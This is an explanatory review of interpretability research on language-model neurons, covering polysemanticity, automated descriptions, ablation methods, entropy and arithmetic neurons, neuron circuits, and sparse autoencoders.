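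This can happen because a dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible text, and similar sentences lie close together in activation space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction may therefore resemble one another. The units in this study were entries of the vectors that BERT's layers output, which correspond to the residual stream rather than to MLP neurons, so there was less reason to expect them to have clearer meanings than random directions. Still, the result means that a coherent set of top texts is weak evidence that a neuron has one meaning, and that interpretations should be checked on other data.

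*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) used sparse probes to look for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. In early layers, several neurons together represented word combinations such as "social security", but each of these neurons also responded to many unrelated combinations. For example, if one neuron responded to "social security" and "steam engine", and another to "social security" and "blood pressure", only "social security" would activate both. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single property of the context, such as the language of the text.

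We would expect the early-layer result from superposition. However, as with Hänni and colleagues' random weights, a successful probe shows only that a researcher can combine the neurons in this way, not that later layers do.

Also in 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and then predict the neuron's activations from its description (*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*). The descriptions explained over half the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who started the project, calls this the most generous measure the team used. He also recalls that in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023), a person rated the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis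 about it.

The share of neurons with a clear role could be higher than the 1.7 per cent figure. A description can score badly because the neuron is hard to describe, the model that wrote the description missed the pattern, or the model that guessed the activations used the description poorly. High scores were not fully reliable either. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in the generated descriptions were documented by Huang and colleagues (2023). By then, many researchers had turned from neurons to directions learned by a separate network.

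Later work described in more detail what neurons do at different depths. Voita and colleagues (2024) identified neurons that detect single tokens or short token sequences, and Stolfo and colleagues (2024) found neurons that regulate how confident a prediction is. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together, and had a language model classify what each group does. Neurons in groups that complete words were most common in the first layer, with a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Neurons in retrieval and calculation groups peaked around layers 17 to 22, those in grammar groups were more concentrated from layer 18 onwards, and those in groups that promote or suppress particular tokens were mostly in the last layers. These results only partly fit the progression from superficial patterns to meaning that Geva and colleagues described. Shilov and colleagues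 warn that the model's labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

### Allowing a neuron several descriptions

If a neuron responds to both French text and recipes, a single description must omit one of them or be too vague to be useful. The PRISM method (Kopf et al., 2025) groups the texts that activate a neuron and describes each group separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) also allows several concepts per neuron.

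More descriptions of a neuron will usually cover more of the texts that activate it, even if those texts are grouped arbitrarily. With one description per passage, 20 descriptions could fit 20 passages perfectly. The descriptions therefore have to predict activations on passages that weren't used to write them. Even if they do, the number of descriptions doesn't reliably show how many meanings the neuron has. If a neuron responds only to sport, a method that divides the texts into five groups can still produce five descriptions, one for football, one for tennis and so on.

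*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) links each concept to a range of a neuron's activation values. In the earlier example, an activation of 9 would indicate French and an activation of 4 would indicate a recipe. The activation of a neuron that responds to both concepts can then show which one is present, as long as their ranges overlap little.

How common each concept is also matters. Suppose that 90 per cent of the neuron's activations on recipes lie between 3 and 5, but only 10 per cent of those on French text do. If the text contains 20 times as many French tokens as recipe tokens, an activation in that range is more than twice as likely to come from French text as from a recipe. The next layer also receives the outputs of other neurons, so it does not have to rely on this one number.

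### Strong activations in a larger model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also treat strong and weak activations differently. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides an MLP layer's neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. They found that most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the model comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

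Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero on every pass through the model raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. If the loss started at 2, this would be a rise of 0.058, or a fall of about 6 per cent in the typical probability of the correct token. Looking mainly at strong activations therefore seems reasonable in this model, although the weaker ones still have some effect.

To decide whether a neuron had several meanings, Tigges and colleagues then looked at its causes and effects as well as the texts that activated it. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons used the result. They grouped similar cases into what they call modes, so two kinds of text that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their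 effect. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons by running experiments on them, and the researchers tested these descriptions in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A model uses the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95 per cent accuracy |
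| A model guesses the strong activations token by token, and the guesses replace the neuron's real activations | The guesses undo 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most that could be undone |
| A model writes new text that should activate the neuron | The text activates it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The accuracy figure overstates the model's success, partly because random text is usually easy to rule out. Telling Colorado from Utah would be a harder test than telling Colorado from random text. Most of the passages the model flags as active could also be wrong if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose the neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the model is wrong on 5 per cent of active passages and 5 per cent of inactive ones. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer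 than 2 per cent of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

Testing a description on newly written text is a better check against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, since the description has to work outside the corpus. But the test only confirms that the neuron responds to what the description mentions, so a neuron that responds to both French and recipes would pass with the description "French". Replacing the real activations with guesses accounts for how much each error affects the model, which a correlation does not. However, the 73 per cent figure applies only to strong activations.

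*The Expert Strikes Back* used sparse probes to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense models, which use all their neurons for every token. Neurons in the experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and the difference grew as models used a smaller share of their experts at a time.

The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the result about weak activations extends to other models. For 23 open models, 17 of them dense, it measured how many neurons each must keep per token if the loss is to rise by no more than the same 2.9 per cent. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8 per cent) in each layer's chosen experts, and had removed none from an extra expert that is always in use. Dense models needed a larger share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5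 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction therefore means examining more neurons in a larger model.

Interpretations of neurons are already good enough for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons for detecting harmful text based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and their output vectors. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

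### Why one neuron can seem to have several meanings

A neuron that responds to both French text and recipes could do so for at least four reasons:

| Explanation | Why the neuron responds to both | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | The layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some feature directions overlap | Later layers use more features than the layer has neurons, despite the interference |
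| Rotated features | The two features have orthogonal directions that do not line up with single neurons | Rotating the axes gives each feature an axis of its own |
| Accident of training | Both features happened to settle on this neuron, and training did not separate them | Other starting weights produce different pairs, even when there are neurons to spare |
| One broader pattern | The texts share a property that observers have missed | The neuron responds to new texts with that property that are neither French nor recipes |

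A neuron can be polysemantic because of superposition, a rotation, accidents of training, or more than one of these. Its top-activating texts cannot distinguish superposition from a rotation, because the neuron responds to multiple features either way. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know the directions of all the layer's features. All three causes can occur in small networks, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained language model.

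Cammarata argues that most of the remaining cases are broader patterns. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, he and his co-authors presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, and that rounded shapes suppress it. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (Head Topics) adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train to the examples that activate it.

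These extra cases are good evidence, because no one would expect a neuron that detects only "cats and cars" to respond to pool tables. According to Head Topics, a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. Researchers could measure how much the shape explains by testing the neuron on round-faced cats and on V shapes with no object in them.

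Some language neurons are also more consistent than they look. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded mainly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". Other neurons looked inconsistent because of the tool used to study them. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool examined only the text before each activation, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next.

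Other neurons respond to inputs that share no single property. Cammarata describes one that first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch that grows smaller branches. The gradient formula allows this growth but does not require the new input to be related to the old ones in a way people would recognise.

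This kind of chain makes the claim harder to test. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" is easy to follow, but with enough steps one could connect almost any two concepts. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. A useful check would be to show judges pairs of responses from the same neuron, mixed with pairs from different neurons, without telling them which is which. If the judges called many of the mismatched pairs related, a high rate of related pairs from the same neuron would be weak evidence for the claim.

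Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 per cent had two related jobs. He and his colleagues did not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

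Cammarata says that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected to him. In the small samples of neurons that he examined more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations.

The 90 per cent figure and the 1.7 per cent figure from 2023 come from different models and criteria, and thezvi warns against comparing them directly. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) provides a better comparison. It reports that Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 study, and now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The neurons have not changed since 2023, so the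 whole increase must come from better tools and a different criterion. The new figure does not contradict the old one, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if no description explains half the variance in its activations.

The essay also challenges superposition more directly. The 2020 work included a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit like it. A network benefits from storing a feature in superposition only if a later layer reads it, so his finding removes an important example. But the circuit comes from an image model, and Gurnee and colleagues' findings on word combinations in early layers still need an explanation.

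He also trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. In the smaller versions, neurons responded to broader categories, such as all cars, and did not start responding to unrelated things. This counts against a simple version of superposition in which features share neurons at random. It conflicts less with the results from the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, which sometimes merged features that appeared together when space was limited. Kinds of car are much more alike than the independent features in most of those experiments.

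Evidence from neurons' outputs also favours the view that they rarely mix unrelated concepts, at least in what they add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still add a single concept. The "John" neuron looks polysemantic if one judges it by the texts that activate it, which include references to a password cracker and a Gospel, but it adds the same name in both cases.

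## What happens when neurons are switched off

The "John" neuron adds a direction for a name to the residual stream, but a neuron's output does not always affect the prediction. Later layers may not use it, may cancel it, or may receive the same information from other neurons. Researchers test whether a neuron matters by changing its activation while the model is running and measuring how the prediction changes. The most common such intervention is ablation, which replaces the activation with a value that does not depend on the current text.

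### Choosing the replacement value

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation a_i with a value c, which changes the layer's output by (c − a_i) u_i. Zero ablation sets c to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over a collection of texts. If a neuron's average activation is 3 and its activation on French text is 5, then on French text zero ablation removes 5u_i and mean ablation removes 2u_i. On a text where the activation is 3, mean ablation changes nothing, but zero ablation removes 3u_i, which later layers normally receive.

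*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), zero ablation can also push a model far outside its usual range of activations, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value. Mean ablation avoids much of this problem, but it removes only information that varies across the collection of texts. If all the texts are French and the neuron's activation is always about 5, mean ablation leaves the signal for French in place.

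Resample ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a different text. Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that damages the model's performance least (Li and Janson, 2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*).

A group of neurons is necessary for a prediction if ablating the group changes the prediction substantially. It is sufficient if the prediction survives when researchers keep the group and ablate the other neurons. A group can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, if two neurons each provide enough information to choose the right verb, the model can still predict that verb when researchers ablate either one alone.

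### Estimating the effect of an ablation

Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, and testing each one separately would take a run of the model per neuron for every text. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. Shilov and colleagues used this attribution score, where p is the probability of the token that the model considers most likely:

$$\text{score}_i = \left| a_i \, \frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial a_i} \right|$$

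If a neuron has an activation of 2 and the gradient of ln p with respect to that activation is 0.3, setting the activation to zero should lower ln p by about 0.6. The token's probability, p, would then fall to about 55 per cent of its original value.

This first-order estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero. It can be badly wrong when the model is confident. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a neuron with an activation of 6 makes the right token's score 6 higher than the other's. The right token has a probability of 0.998, so the gradient is only about 0.0025 and the attribution score is 0.015. Setting the activation to zero would make the tokens equally likely and lower ln p by 0.69, more than 40 times the estimate. Researchers therefore test the neurons that attribution selects, as Yao and colleagues did.

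### Selective units in image networks

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), one of the best-known ablation studies, suggested that the units that are easiest to interpret may not be the important ones. It measured how selectively units in image classifiers responded to one class of image. The selectivity index is the difference between a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and its average on all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. For example, a unit that averages 9 on images of the digit 7 and 1 on images of other digits has an index of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8.

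Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero and measured each unit's importance by how much the loss on test images rose. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In networks that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others. The researchers set units to zero rather than to their mean activation because using the mean had done more damage in the photograph networks.

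These results show that selectivity for a class is a poor guide to a unit's importance, but they don't show that interpretable units are unimportant. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not measure selectivity for features. A unit that detects fur, for example, would have a low index because several kinds of animal have fur. The loss was also an average over all classes. Removing a unit that matters for only one class in ten may have no effect on 90 per cent of the images.

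### Damage that the network hides

Switching off a component can also make it look less important than it is, because other components change their contributions in response. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one attention layer from a language model during factual recall caused another attention layer to have a larger effect. This surprised them because models never undergo such damage in normal use.

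*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites work by Rushing and Nanda, who attribute such self-repair partly to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before later parts of the model use it. For example, rescaling a residual stream of (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing the component that wrote the 4 leaves (3, 0), which rescales to (1, 0). The first entry rises from 0.6 to 1 although no other component has responded to the removal. Rushing and Nanda attribute another part of the self-repair to a small number of neurons that normally erase some of a signal and erase less when the signal is weaker.

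### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons change how confident a prediction is through this rescaling. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer that have large write weights but hardly change the score of any particular token. They call these entropy neurons because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

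An entropy neuron makes the residual stream vector longer, so layer normalisation shrinks everything else in it. Suppose that without the neuron, two tokens would have scores of 4 and 2, giving the first a probability of 0.88. If the neuron doubles the vector's length, the scores become 2 and 1 and the probability falls to 0.73. The first token is still more likely, but the model is less confident.

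To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons in GPT-2 Small twice, once normally and once with the rescaling factor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two ablations had about the same effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, holding the factor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. These neurons write almost entirely along about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and those dozen have very little influence on any token's score, so a list of the tokens these neurons promote would be uninformative.

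One entropy neuron slightly raised the loss when the model's prediction was right, but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. The researchers also gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy whose tokens are easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the original passage, the entropy of the model's predictions in the copy fell by up to 70 per cent.

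Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including Gemma and Llama 2, although the effects varied. They also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from each token's general frequency. The texts that activate either kind of neuron may share no topic, so someone looking for a concept could mistake a neuron with a consistent role for a polysemantic one.

### Finding the neurons for subject–verb agreement

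A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest circuits of neurons that could account for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They used four types of phrase, such as "The parents", which takes "are", and "The athlete that the managers like", which takes a singular verb. For each type, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural examples and tested them on 40 other pairs.

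They measured how much higher the model scored the correct form of the verb than the wrong one. Let m(C) be the average difference when researchers keep only the neurons in circuit C and mean-ablate the rest. If M is the whole model and ∅ is the case with every neuron ablated, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the average difference is 4 in the whole model and 0 with all neurons ablated. A circuit that preserves a difference of 3.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95. The researchers also ablate the circuit and keep all the other neurons, to check whether those neurons can produce the difference without it. If they can't, the same formula should give a value close to zero.

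Arora and colleagues first ranked neurons with integrated gradients. This method changes a neuron's activation in small steps from its value in the singular version of a phrase to its value in the plural version, or the reverse, and averages the gradient over the steps. They got better results with RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation. For that calculation, RelP treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the curve of each neuron's gate. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations in the two versions of the phrase, multiplied by the gradient.

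RelP also halves the gradient for gated neurons, which multiply two values together, because it would otherwise count their product twice. If the values are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each value by its gradient gives 6 both times, for a total of 12. These simplifications affect only the ranking of neurons, and Arora and colleagues tested the selected neurons in the original model.

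About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made from entries of the MLP layers' outputs instead of neurons had to be about 100 times as large. This fits the idea that neurons, unlike the outputs, are a privileged basis. The result also held in two Gemma 2 models and with a ranking that did not use singular–plural pairs.

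The counts treat the same neuron at two positions in a phrase as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Yao and colleagues found even smaller sets in Pythia, but they used a weaker test and included only neurons at the subject. In both cases, a small share of the neurons accounts for most of a grammatical distinction, although 100 neurons are still too many to understand easily.

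### A question with an intermediate step

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. Answering could involve first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving Austin. For this example, attribution selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose automated descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups:

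| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in English or several languages |
| State | 6 | States and statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Houston, or various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts in which the name of a capital is due |
| Say Austin | 3 | Austin, or words ending in "un" |

Multiplying the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "State", and the changes fitted the groups' proposed roles. When the "Texas" group was suppressed, the model still gave a state capital, but for a different state. This suggests that the group's two neurons help carry the result of the intermediate step from Dallas to Texas, and that other neurons determine that the answer should be a capital.

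In tests on 50 questions of this kind, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could usually switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state.

Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group responds only to Dallas, which shows why descriptions of single neurons can be misleading. The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because they had clear descriptions, and the other 234 may contribute to the same steps. Multiplying activations by numbers as large as 4 can also produce effects that do not occur in normal use.

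### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Researchers have come closer to explaining what each neuron contributes in arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers and answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the residual stream from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Across questions about months, this worked more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

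Most of the addition takes place in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carried the result, then selected the 28 neurons in that layer (0.2 per cent of its total) whose write weights lay most closely along those directions. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86 per cent. Most of that smaller drop came from sums of two large numbers, and the researchers suspect they missed some neurons needed for these.

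The neurons form separate groups that track the sum on cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the cycle of 10, for example, the model represents the sum's last digit as an angle on a circle. A sum of 22 corresponds to two tenths of a full turn, or 72 degrees. Each neuron writes in a fixed direction, and their combined outputs point towards the correct angle.

In a simplified version with two neurons, one writes along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). Activations of 0.31 and 0.95 then give an angle of 72 degrees, which means a last digit of 2. The neurons have to be read together because 0.31 alone would also fit an 8, and 0.95 alone would also fit a 3.

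Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Ablating only these two made the model give more probability to neighbouring numbers, such as 13 or 15 instead of 14. Other neurons respond to combinations that seem unrelated. One responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". The sums are 13, 13 and 33, which all fall at the same point on a cycle of 10. This pattern would be hard to guess from a list of texts that activate the neuron.

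Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only addition, and they did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February.

### Searching for groups without choosing a task

In all these circuit studies, the researchers decided in advance which behaviour to examine. Shilov and colleagues searched for groups in Llama-3.1-8B without first choosing a behaviour. They used ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

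For each prompt, they calculated the attribution scores at the last token and noted the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They then linked neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than chance would predict. If two neurons each appear for 1 per cent of the ten million prompts, they would appear together for about 1,000 prompts by chance, so only a much higher number suggests a connection. They used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups at six levels of detail, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

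They tested the groups on new prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token. To measure how much the prediction changed, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of token t before and after the intervention:

$$D = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

A divergence of zero means the prediction has not changed. If the model was originally almost certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability has fallen to about 0.82, and 0.7 means it has fallen to about 0.5.

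A group of neurons passed for a prompt if three conditions held. Removing the group had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Keeping the group while removing the other neurons in the same layers had to cause a divergence of no more than 0.2. Removing nearly all the neurons in those layers had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7, because otherwise any group would seem sufficient in layers that did not matter. The researchers always kept a few neurons that had high scores on a large share of all prompts.

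### Six neurons after the word "an"

One of the groups has six neurons, each in a different layer, and makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing the group changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the group of six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing the group caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When they kept only the group and four always-active neurons out of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, the median divergence was 0.053, so nearly all the neurons in those layers were unnecessary for these predictions.

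Removing everything except the four always-active neurons caused a median divergence of 3.15, less than removing the six neurons alone. This may be because the remaining neurons make words such as "crucial" more likely, and the six neurons normally counteract this effect.

The researchers then tested every subset of the group on 100 prompts, with the layers' other neurons still removed apart from the always-active ones:

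| Members of the group kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
| The neurons in layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the result on its own, yet removing it from the full group barely changes the result. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six mattered here. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which several neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another. The gradient formula allows this duplication.

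Some groups are not redundant. In a group of seven neurons that helps copy names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A large effect from an ablation is good evidence that a neuron matters, but a small effect could mean either that the neuron is unimportant or that others can replace it.

### How much small groups explain

The search found thousands of groups. Some determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", others close brackets or multiply numbers, and one pair of neurons makes the word "fraction" less likely. A language model classified 42 per cent of the groups it examined as completing common phrases. Another 3 per cent dealt with grammar, but they accounted for 15 per cent of the prompts that the classified groups explained, because the same grammatical choices occur in many texts.

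Overall, small groups of neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when a single group had to explain at least four layers at once, and to 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. Groups limited to 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7 per cent of prompts. These explanations are partial because they leave out the attention layers and any untested MLP layers.

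Which neurons are grouped together matters, but it does not account for the whole figure. In a smaller comparison, groups with neurons shuffled between them explained about 3 per cent of prompts, compared with about 10 per cent for the real groups. A shuffled group may pass if it contains one particularly important neuron.

Nearly 90 per cent of prompts remain unexplained. The model's predictions for some of them may depend on too many neurons for a small group to explain. But the method could also have missed small groups, because it placed each neuron in only one group at each level of detail and relied on attribution scores that can be inaccurate. When Shilov and colleagues looked for the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 14 of the 15 used for weekdays but only 17 of the 28 used for ordinary addition.

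The method also covered only the last token of each prompt, so it would miss neurons that act at earlier tokens, such as the agreement neurons at the subject of a sentence. Searching across positions would help show how much of the gap comes from this restriction.

*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) offers some evidence that connections between neurons are sparse throughout a model. For each neuron, Knittel and Pfister ranked the earlier neurons and attention outputs that might influence it. They scored each earlier neuron by multiplying the variance of its activation by the square of the overlap between its write weights and the later neuron's read weights. An earlier neuron with a variance of 4 and an overlap of 0.5 scores 1. One with a variance of 0.01 and an overlap of 2 scores 0.04, because its contribution hardly changes from text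 to text.

In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, keeping a small share of these inputs and setting the rest to their averages preserved most of a neuron's behaviour. Doing this for all neurons at once left the quality of the models' predictions largely unchanged, as long as not too many inputs were removed. However, a prediction can still involve many neurons even if each has few important inputs. If 1,000 neurons affect a prediction and each depends on a separate set of 50 earlier neurons, tracing the prediction back one step involves 50,000 neurons.

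## Neurons compared with features found by dictionary learning

Circuits built from neurons can be small, but the neurons in them often have more than one apparent role. Since 2023, many researchers have looked for clearer units by training a second network to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. They call this method dictionary learning and the entries features, though the entries are only estimates of the model's features. Much recent research is about how good these estimates are.

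### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common tool for dictionary learning is the sparse autoencoder. Let h be the vector of a layer's activations at one token. The encoder computes a strength z_j for every entry on the list, and the decoder adds up the entries' directions d_j in proportion to those strengths:

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot h + c_j) \qquad\qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

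Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce the average of

$$L = |h - \hat h|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j |d_j|$$

The first part is the error in reconstructing h. The second is a penalty on total activity, which leaves most strengths at zero for any given token. Templeton and colleagues include the length of d_j in the penalty because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every z_j and double every d_j, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

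The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. For example, if a feature with a direction of length 1 has a true strength of 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.9. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

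Suppose a layer has three neurons, and an autoencoder has learned a "French" feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a "recipe" feature with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8):

| Text | Strength of "French" | Strength of "recipe" | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French news | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| English recipe | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| French recipe | 10 | 5 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 8 | 4 |

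Neuron 1 is polysemantic, and its activation of 9 on the French recipe is the sum of 6 from "French" and 3 from "recipe". Neuron 1's activation alone isn't enough to work out that split, but the encoder takes all three neurons as input. With encoder weights of (0, 1.25, 0) and (0, 0, 1.25), it recovers the strengths 10 and 5. The penalty is lower for these directions than for the neurons' own axes. For an English recipe, it is 5λ with the "recipe" feature, but would be 7λ if the list had one entry per neuron.

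A transcoder has the same parts as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the vector that enters the layer. Each of its features therefore has a read direction and a write direction, as a neuron does. Because a transcoder imitates the layer's computation instead of describing the activations at one point in the model, researchers can put it in the layer's place and trace a prediction through its features.

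### What made the method persuasive

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They split the layer's activations into thousands of features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. Raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Nobody knew at the time whether the method would work on a large model.

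Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied dictionary learning to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then publicly available from Anthropic. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they reproduced at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to sarcasm or to errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. When the researchers changed a feature's strength, the model's output changed in a way that fitted the feature's description.

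These examples are strong evidence that the model contains meaningful directions, but weaker evidence against neurons as the meaningful units. The researchers decomposed the residual stream halfway through the model, and the residual stream has no privileged basis. They chose it partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to judge whether the features captured the model's computations.

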